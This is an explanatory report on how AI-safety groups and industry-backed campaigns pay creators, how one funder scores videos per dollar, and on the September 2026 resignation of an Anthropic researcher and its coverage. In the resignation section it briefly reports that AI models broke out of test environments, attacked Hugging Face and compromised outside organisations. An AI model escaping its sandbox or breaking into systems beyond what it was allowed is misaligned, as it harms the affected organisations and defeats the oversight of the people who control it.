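The roughly two dozen AI campaigns Dowdell found served more than one interest. Many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the people behind Build American AI. Others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, while Build American AI was paying lifestyle creators to warn about China as a rival. Three promoted articles were cautious about AI, so someone on the safety side may also have used the firm.

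Far more money goes to elections. OpenAI, Anthropic, and individuals including Brockman, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, also complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs financed largely by Leading the Future. It alleges that they sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). If that is right, the public can't tell whether any of the money went to creators.

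### The quality-adjusted viewer-minute

Urban Legend's clients can count clicks. AI safety groups want something harder to count, such as a viewer who understands an argument or changes career because of it. Marcus Abramovitch, who gives out grants through the funding site Manifund, proposed a unit for comparing their videos in September 2025. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, defines it as follows:

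quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the total viewing time. The 27-minute film *Writing Doom*, by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total was 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or about 4.56 million minutes. Shepherd won a $20,000 prize for the film. If that is taken as the cost, the film produced about 228 minutes of viewing per dollar before any weighting.

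The result depends on both assumptions. The prize isn't a production budget, and one commenter thought the film had cost less, at least without counting Shepherd's own time. If it cost $10,000, the result doubles to 456 minutes per dollar. The assumption that viewers watched a third of the film is only a rule of thumb. Viewers watched 12% of another creator's most viewed podcasts on average, and at that share the result would be 82 minutes per dollar at the original cost.

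The other three terms are weights:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for someone with more influence. Abramovitch suggests that it could reach a billion for a video watched only by the American president.
- **Fidelity** is how well a minute gets its message across, compared with an average minute of Robert Miles's videos. If two minutes of a video are worth one of Miles's, it scores 0.5.
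- **Alignment of message** runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the funder wants. A funder who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI half as valuable, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

Abramovitch gave Miles's videos a combined weight of 12 and Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips 0.1. With the same number of viewers, *Writing Doom* would score about 2,740 per dollar using Miles's weight and 23 using Trazzi's.

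Fidelity concerns whether a message is understood, so a false message can still score well. Someone scoring the Species video about blackmail could mark it down for misdescribing the experiment, but the formula doesn't require them to check its accuracy.

### How the channels ranked

In calculating costs, Abramovitch valued unpaid work at the salary a creator could have earned elsewhere, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Species and the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, which both earn their own income, did best, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent so much.

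Good channels produced 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8. These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage because the 10 and the 8 are unweighted. A channel whose weights multiply to 2 needs 75 minutes of actual viewing per dollar to score 150.

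One forum member recalculated the rankings without the quality weights. The combined score below counts views per dollar and minutes per dollar equally, each measured against the average channel.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| *Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.02 |
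| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| *The Inside View*, Trazzi's YouTube channel | 7 | 0.27 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips rank first on views and fifth on the combined score. AI in Context and Species do well on both measures, so their high rankings depend less on how much someone values long videos over short ones.

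Some of the data were also wrong. Trazzi pointed out that Abramovitch had underestimated the time people spent on the TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. With the corrected time and Abramovitch's cost estimate, the clips produced 160 unweighted minutes per dollar, not 18. The 17 million views attributed to the Future of Life Institute's podcast covered everything on its channel, including older films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about a million views for the podcast alone.

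Miles said he had received about $300,000 in grants, while Abramovitch had put Miles's costs at $1 million. Miles also noted that the study left out his Computerphile videos, which would raise the total from about 32 million minutes to at least 121 million. Austin Chen of Manifund, who worked on the study with Abramovitch, answered that the $1 million included the value of Miles's unpaid years, which explains the cost but not the missing videos.

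### Objections and replies

The most basic complaint was that people can watch a video without believing it. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that the real aim was to get people to think, change careers, protest or write to the government, but defended minutes as an imperfect substitute that anyone could measure.

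The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, measures its results more directly, according to its founder. It surveys people on whether AI could cause human extinction and counts those whose answer changes after they see an article or video. It estimated that an average of 22% changed their minds and did not change back. It also put its work at 254 unweighted minutes per dollar, close to the figure for *Writing Doom*, but based this mostly on circulation and said it might be too high.

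Others wanted to count what viewers did. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video urging people to email their representatives using a tool that ControlAI had built. By Trazzi's account, it led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A ControlAI collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, produced far fewer. Trazzi thought this was because Siliconversations had devoted the whole video to the request, while other creators put a link underneath. But counting emails would favour videos that ask for something easy, and would miss long-term effects, such as a student who watches Miles and becomes a researcher years later.

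Commenters also disagreed about whether the hundredth minute someone watches is worth as much as the first. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the second gives more total minutes. Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but would prefer the hour-long video if it reached 5 or 6 million. He also asked when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone acts on a video of any length, and that short clips are useful because they lead YouTube or TikTok to recommend more videos on the subject.

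Trazzi thought both the data and the weights were unfair, and scored *The Inside View* at 2.7, compared with Abramovitch's 0.2. Abramovitch replied that anyone could copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights. He based Miles's high audience weight partly on asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He said he found most of these people at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event. Their answers are decent evidence of who influences people near the AI safety movement, but poor evidence about anyone else.

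Shapira, whose *Doom Debates* ranked near the bottom, objected that the method penalizes young channels, which spend money before they have an audience. Abramovitch preferred to score past results because every creator would predict growth. Another reader noted that the ranking left out failed channels, which would lead a funder to expect too much from the next applicant.

Abramovitch and Chen had a stake in the results, since Manifund pays for videos of this kind. Abramovitch had also publicly criticised Trazzi's Manifund grant, though he denied setting the weights to make Trazzi look bad. Chen defended publishing early, saying "it's good to have some made-up numbers", and both asked for corrections. The numbers are useful for finding large differences in cost, but too rough to justify choosing between channels with similar scores.

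### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Safety groups fund a network of nonprofits and creators, and some of the work they pay for looks like independent opinion. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' negative feelings about AI, but safety groups are unlikely to be the main source of those feelings. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. The anger at OpenAI's resort trip was also about energy, water and jobs. Safety groups pay for videos on some of those subjects too, so they may have added to the discontent.

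Sacks is also a party to this dispute. He has launched his own AI super PAC, and Model Republic linked several of the campaigns it traced to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit connected to him.

Super PACs opposed to the AI safety movement make a stronger complaint, that the rules it wants would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he saw "a real risk" of advocates being too friendly with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose main concerns are fairness and civil rights, complained that money on both sides had polarised the field and drawn attention away from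 harms already happening.

Hank Green defended his paid work with ControlAI by saying that he wanted viewers to hear a range of views about a powerful technology. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also has doubts about extinction, which a sponsor would be unlikely to pay him to express. This is a good answer to the charge that ControlAI bought his opinion, but it doesn't settle whether *SciShow* would have covered the topic without the money. Agenda-setting research suggests that the choice of topic matters even when the presenter stays neutral.

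### What creators have to disclose

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission says anyone who endorses a product should disclose a connection to the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. Payment, free products and free travel all count. The disclosure has to be hard to miss, so a line hidden in a video's description isn't enough. A guest who praised ChatGPT after a free stay at Wildflower Farms would therefore have had to mention the stay, even if OpenAI had not required a post.

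Political messages are harder to classify. A mother who tells her followers that she is on "Team USA" in the AI race, for example, isn't selling anything or naming a candidate. The commission's guides define a product broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, but the commission polices commerce, and American courts strongly protect political speech. The Federal Election Commission requires a disclaimer on many political advertisements that a group pays to place online, but it has not clearly extended that requirement to creators whom a group pays to post on their own accounts.

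British rules have a similar gap. Under consumer law and the advertising industry's code, creators must make it obvious when a company has paid them to promote a product, usually with the label "Ad". The Advertising Standards Authority doesn't regulate advertisements whose main purpose is to influence voters. Election law requires paid digital political material to name whoever is behind it, but this requirement mainly covers parties, candidates, office-holders and referendums. It usually wouldn't cover a sponsored video about the dangers of superintelligence or about the need to beat China.

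Fellowships and grants fit these rules even less well. A Frame fellow might publish dozens of videos in eight weeks, none written for a sponsor, though the fellowship influenced the subject of most of them. Naming the fellowship in a note on each AI video would give viewers the information they need and take the creator almost no effort.

### Advertising, grants and licensing at established outlets

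Newspapers and magazines also take money from AI companies, but they usually keep advertising sales separate from news reporting. This separation is weakest when an advertisement is written to look like an article. In the campaigns Dowdell traced, four of the five articles from the site Trending Politics were labeled "Sponsored" there, but most of the influencers who linked to the campaign articles did not mention any payment.

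Foundations also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include Coefficient Giving, pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. The Pulitzer Center, with money from other foundations, supports investigations into the harm AI does now. In these arrangements, the donor chooses a subject and the newsroom's editors decide what to print. Frame's 60% rule also sets a subject, but its fellows have no editor to reject a weak video or insist that they contact the other side. Build American AI went further by also supplying scripts.

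Many publishers now have a direct financial interest in AI companies, which pay to use their articles. *The Atlantic* has a partnership with OpenAI and is suing another AI company, Cohere, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and later licensed its work to Amazon. Such a publisher could gain from friendly coverage of one AI company and hostile coverage of another.

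Publishers told *The Atlantic* that even good licensing deals bring in much less than they lose when people read an AI summary instead of visiting their sites, so publishers may have more reason to resent AI companies than to please them. *The Atlantic*'s review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticized warnings like the book's for helping AI companies, which suggests the magazine wasn't trying to please OpenAI.

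The usual safeguard against conflicts of interest is to disclose them to readers. The Inquirer's article on safety groups and creators quotes an OpenAI executive and soon afterwards discloses, in brackets, that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI.

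## September 2026: a resignation post on X and the coverage that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Five days later the first post had 169 million views, far more than any earlier resignation over AI safety had drawn. ControlAI's two most successful sponsored videos got fewer than two million views each, though X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, which takes far less attention than playing a video.

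### The first evening

*The Wall Street Journal* published the news first. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*, Ramkumar (2026) wrote that Coxon was leaving the industry because he didn't want to join a rush to build systems that could improve themselves. Coxon said colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things might be out of control by the end of 2027.

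Coxon published his first post at 5:04 p.m. California time, according to the time encoded in its X post number. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces several of the posts that followed. In them, Coxon argued that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and gain real power. He wrote that the people building them sincerely thought AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private. He said Anthropic's leaders understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought the remedy might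 include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon suggested little that ordinary readers could do. As a column in Fortune (2026) complained, he mainly appealed to other researchers, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving the company, replied at 6:27 p.m., 83 minutes after the first post. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

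Unlike most people who state a p(doom), Hubinger specified both an outcome and a period. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out a few hours later, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that this was one person's estimate and not a company forecast. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to worry more, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

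### From Wednesday to Sunday

By Wednesday 9 September the story was in newspapers and on television. Huamani (2026) covered it for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* and reminded readers that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments that summer and got into real computer systems. NPR's radio programme *All Things Considered* ran an item that afternoon. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) was a seven-minute interview with Ramkumar, the *Journal* reporter.

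Coxon spoke to Axios, WIRED and TIME. He had a Wikipedia article by the end of Wednesday, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes the resignation in an AI-written entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

Anthropic responded more slowly than its employees did. It did not answer HuffPost's first request for comment, according to *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a ContentGrip article for marketing professionals. A spokesperson later said the company had long been open about AI's risks and built models with strong safeguards. Until then, journalists seeking Anthropic's position had only the personal posts of Hubinger and his colleagues.

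Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, had already been working on a bill to pause AI development and promised to introduce it. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

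Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had long expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he, too, now warned of a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term" and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it. He shared much of Coxon's fear but drew the opposite conclusion about where to work.

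On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) compared Amodei's essay with Coxon's thread and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon wanted governments to consider a temporary ban and objected to a private company deciding when to begin the final stage. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and proposed that Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

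Journalists published very different view counts that week, mainly because the number was rising as they wrote. *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), published on 10 September by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, gives one of the later figures. Coxon's interview with Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives one of the earlier ones.

| Date | Views of Coxon's first post | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 8–9 September | Nearly 76 million | Deadline, in ContentGrip |
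| 9 September | More than 100 million | Huamani |
| 9 September | More than 115 million | Axios |
| 10 September | 159 million | Newton |
| 13 September, morning | 169 million | paddo |

The post had received about two-thirds of its final view count by Wednesday, and it gained only 10 million views between Thursday and Sunday. By Sunday it had 790,000 likes, roughly one for every 214 views.

### How long Coxon worked at Anthropic

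Coxon wrote in his first post that he had spent a combined three years at the two companies. Many readers took this to mean that he knew Anthropic well, and critics then accused him of exaggerating.

Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, and says critics put his stay at six weeks. These accounts can't all be right, because a July start would give him at most ten weeks there by 8 September, while four months implies a start in early May.

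Coxon's own figure is the best available because it fits the six-month vesting rule he described, though he had a reason to prefer the longest figure. The figures differ by a few weeks or months, and under all of them he spent most of the three years at OpenAI. Ramkumar's article reported from the start that he moved to Anthropic only in 2026.

His short stay limits what he could have seen, and he worked on pretraining rather than safety. More importantly, he also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. Readers of his first post, in which he stated flatly that neither company was acting responsibly, could easily have assumed that he had witnessed wrongdoing.

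Giving up the shares made it harder to accuse Coxon of frightening people for money. He kept shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would probably make those less valuable too.

### Why earlier resignations drew less attention

Jan Leike's May 2024 post about leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, got about one million when he resigned in February 2026. Both had held more senior safety jobs than Coxon, so expertise doesn't explain why Coxon's post drew more views.

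Wording may explain some of it. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a dispute about management. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, but the letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer made fun of it. Coxon said in short sentences who was in danger, who was responsible and how soon the harm might come. But Geoffrey Hinton, who had far better credentials, had also spoken plainly in 2023.

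paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time a senior employee agreed in public and attached a number. The timing makes this plausible, since Hubinger replied within the first hour and a half and reporters had his words by the next morning. However, his post had 41 million views by 10 September, when Coxon's had 159 million. Even if every one of those 41 million had led to a view of Coxon's post, they would account for only about a quarter of its audience. Any larger effect must have come through the news coverage, where Hubinger turned one man's accusation into something his employer's own staff confirmed.

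Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion see others voice it and decide that they can too. This may describe the two OpenAI safety employees who then posted that laboratories should slow down, but it doesn't fit Hubinger very well. Newton cites Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post*, who found that Hubinger had issued similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk where he guessed that an AI able to kill people would do so.

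Coxon's own explanation, in a WIRED interview quoted by Gizmodo, was "a question of timing". In July agents built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had since disclosed that its models had compromised at least three outside organisations. Unlike readers of Leike and Sharma, Coxon's readers could therefore connect his warning with recent incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also published a warning about self-improving AI the weekend before.

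But the incidents can't be the whole explanation either. In July, after the first of them, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts their letter among the earlier warnings that didn't have the same effect. Unlike a joint letter about policy tools, a resignation centres on one person and involves a visible sacrifice.

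Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public mood. Polls showed that opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed them, moved to pause or restrict new ones. People annoyed with AI companies about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe other bad news about them. Sharma's resignation weakens this explanation, because it came in February, just as opinion was turning, and still drew little attention. People can also oppose a local data centre without thinking that AI will kill anyone.

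The remaining possibility is X's software, which selects what each user sees. Coxon had few followers when he posted, so nearly all the views must have come through other people's accounts or X's recommendations. Lichtenberg points to research on information cascades, in which people copy what others have visibly done instead of relying on their own judgement. An arbitrary early advantage, such as the hour of posting or a well-known person's repost, can then make one message spread far more widely than an identical one. Only X could check how much of Coxon's audience came from recommendations.

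The security incidents are the most convincing explanation for why such a post could spread in September but not in February. Hubinger's reply is the best explanation for why journalists treated it as more than another resignation. The total may have reached 169 million rather than 20 million largely by luck. Lichtenberg notes that the number of people who repeat a warning is not evidence that it is true.

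### The claim that somebody orchestrated it

Within a day or two, sceptics noticed that the *Journal* had published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. paddo attributes the gap to a press embargo, in which a reporter receives a story early and agrees when to publish it. That is almost certainly right, since Ramkumar had clearly interviewed Coxon beforehand. The arrangement shows that Coxon planned his departure and wanted a national newspaper to report it, as people who resign to make a point usually do. The gap doesn't show who else knew, and it isn't evidence that anyone paid him or wrote the thread for him.

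A fuller version of the claim concerns who shared the thread in the next half hour. *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post*, on the blog of the software company MindStudio, lists Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI after about six minutes, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, after about ten, and an employee of the funder Coefficient Giving after 27. Calvin's and Kokotajlo's organisations have received grants linked to Jaan Tallinn, and Coxon reportedly held a scholarship in 2022 funded with Dustin Moskovitz's money. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic.

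MindStudio's article calls Coxon "Jacob Kaczynski" throughout, using the Unabomber's surname, and mostly repeats what people were saying online. Its details need checking, but the case is weak even if they are all correct. The *Journal* article was already out, so Calvin had about 24 minutes to read it and look for the thread. Kokotajlo and Coxon had worked at OpenAI at the same time. Some of these people may well have known in advance, because people about to resign on principle tend to tell like-minded friends. Readers are entitled to know about the common funding, which is evidence that these people belong to the same small community but not that a donor arranged anything.

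The donors' supposed motive is also hard to understand. Coxon suggested a ban on improving models while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A ban would have hurt the company, so its investors would have been harming their own holding. Axios reported that other critics had the opposite theory, that Hubinger's reply was fear marketing meant to make Anthropic's technology look more powerful before the sale. For that to work, buyers would have to pay more for shares in a company whose safety staff say it might help to kill them.

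Thorne (2026) made a much broader accusation in *The Birth of a Panic*, published on the conservative site PJ Media. Thorne compared the reaction to Coxon with other supposedly manufactured panics, including those over climate change and COVID, and quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who believes that political money is behind almost all such episodes. This explanation is too general to tell us much about the reaction to Coxon, since it is applied to so many unrelated events.

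Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, replied that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument against the claim that Coxon's audience was bought, but a weaker one against the claim that allies arranged the first half hour, since a post can spread by itself after a small initial push.

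Lovely also gives an example of better evidence of a covert campaign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected Build American AI, the industry-backed advocacy group, to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the debate. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent images and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away. Reporters had found scripts, price offers and tracking links in the paid campaigns against Chinese AI and for chip exports. By comparison, Coxon's critics have produced timestamps and a list of shared donors.

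The *Journal*'s role complicates the distinction between independent and established channels. The thread was independent in the sense that the newspaper's editors could have dropped Ramkumar's article but could not have stopped Coxon from posting. But the article gave readers a reason to trust an account they had never heard of, and the thread gave people without a *Journal* subscription the argument in Coxon's own words. The newspaper's reporter then gave television interviews, and newsletters quoted the thread, the replies and the newspapers together.

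### Who checked facts, heard critics and added context

Established outlets did most of the original reporting, largely because they could get Coxon and Anthropic to talk to them. Ramkumar interviewed Coxon before anyone else and asked the company for comment. Axios established the details about his shares and his four months. Most independent commentators worked from those reports, although paddo checked one rumour himself, a circulating quotation in which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the thread "outlandish". He found no original source, so he left the quotation out of his argument.

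Both kinds of publication made mistakes. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X had counted views. In the online summary of NPR's *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Huo, 2026), Coxon warns that humans "will soon lose control" of the industry's tools, though he had told the *Journal* only that this could happen. Stanciuc called Hubinger's statement unprompted, but Hubinger was answering a colleague's thread. paddo attributed the phrase "broadly accurate" to both Marks and Benton, while the *Fortune* article he cites attributes it to Benton. He also contradicted himself within a single paragraph, writing that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that Coxon had joined in July.

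The best independent coverage provided context as well as the best press coverage did. Newton explained that people worried about safety had founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so employees who think the technology might kill everyone are nothing new there. He admitted that this was why the thread hadn't struck him as important at first. He also disclosed in the opening lines that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton is hard to classify as independent or press, since he controls Platformer but also co-hosts *Hard Fork* for *The New York Times*. Lichtenberg compared the thread with earlier warnings more fully than other writers did, and disclosed that *Fortune*'s journalists had used generative AI in the research.

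The coverage gave more space to the background of the warning than to disagreement with it. Lichtenberg explains at length why the warning spread but quotes nobody who thinks it mistaken. Fortune's critical column objected that Coxon offered no remedy, and people who thought the post was orchestrated objected mainly to his friends. Sceptics who doubt that AI could do what the warning described had been making their case for years, but that case takes longer to explain than a resignation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke did address whether AI could do it, on his personal blog. He went through ways an AI might kill everyone, from nuclear war and the resulting famine to hijacked robots, and then the counterarguments.

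Gizmodo jokingly suggested reading Coxon's gravest sentence aloud at a campfire with a torch under your chin, but the same short article also told readers that the *Journal* had the story first, that Coxon had spent only months at Anthropic, and that he was revealing no secrets. The comedian and commentator Andrew Doyle opened a newsletter, *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026), with the line "Armageddon is trending". He was most surprised that so few people had already known what AI researchers believed.

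Podcasters gave the argument more time. Kokotajlo appeared on *The Joe Rogan Experience* that week, where he could explain his own view of the danger to listeners who might never read a newsletter about AI.

### October to December

Sanders had arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on 10 September. Both men were already concerned with AI, and the attack alone would have justified an inquiry, so it is unclear how much Coxon influenced the briefing or the inquiry.

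In September paddo wrote that Amodei's statement of agreement with Coxon had "changed nothing", which now looks a little too harsh. In October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace before Coxon resigned, and Anthropic still decided for itself how fast to go.

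On 19 November Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and its share price rose 17% on the first day. Talk of extinction from the company's own safety staff evidently hadn't frightened investors off. They had plenty of other reasons to buy, so the sale doesn't show that the warnings worked as marketing.

By early December, Congress had not enacted any of the three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI systems, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. That would take the decision about pace away from the companies, as Coxon had wanted, but it would not impose the ban he suggested.

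## 2023 to 2026: independent critics who reject the warnings

Many of the harshest replies to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread came from people who, like Coxon, publish without an outside editor. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Zitron (2026) wrote that Coxon "does not really care about the actual harms of AI". Bode (2026) called the researchers "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, and Tenbarge (2026) blamed a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*.

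### The critics and their audiences

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At* and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, focuses mainly on money. Subscribers pay $70 a year for an extra weekly issue, usually 10,000 to 18,000 words, analyzing companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in detail. Karl Bode, a technology journalist who writes *The Fine Print*, is mostly angry about American regulators, which he thinks no longer work. Despite his angry tone, he accepts that criminals could use AI to develop bioweapons or take down a power grid, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast.

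Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, where they criticize and mock industry claims. Bender also rejects the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in the 1950s to win a grant, and that it has never referred to one coherent set of technologies.

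Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, take a milder view. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In that essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, rather than to a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

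Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised language models for years but signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He responded to Coxon within about two and a half hours in *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026). He thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon and said too little about current harms, but he found the account of dangerous thinking inside the two companies plausible.

Audience figures for these critics are incomplete. Sidestack, a newsletter directory, lists more than 78,000 free subscribers for Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter and more than 270,000 for Timothy B. Lee's *Understanding AI*.

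The critics also disagree with one another. In her November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, education technology writer Audrey Watters objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's move from "snake oil" to "normal". A forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also attacks their essay, but from the other side, and attributes its popularity to people wanting it to be true.

Like the AI safety movement, the sceptics are a fairly small circle who rely on each other's work. Zitron's account of the Hugging Face attack draws on Cal Newport, a computer scientist who often appears on *Better Offline*. Tenbarge linked to a post by Zitron for the disputed claim that Coxon had spent about six weeks at Anthropic, though Tenbarge acknowledged it might have been a few months.

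### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument from articles and interviews. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies and politicians towards systems that don't exist yet.
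2. Attention and legislative time are limited, so whatever goes to future systems is lost to people whom AI is harming now.
3. Talk of extinction therefore distracts from present harms.

The critics are concerned about many other harms from AI. Zitron complained that Coxon never mentioned people who died after using ChatGPT, or the pollution from gas turbines that power data centres. Lennard (2026) made a similar case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, an established outlet, and added AI weapons to the list. Bode sees the neglected problem as nobody enforcing existing rules.

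Swoboda and colleagues reply that one worry needn't displace another. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs in the same year as the open letters about extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks. These examples are fair, but the paper has a co-author who works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. One counterexample is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

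### What the distraction experiments found

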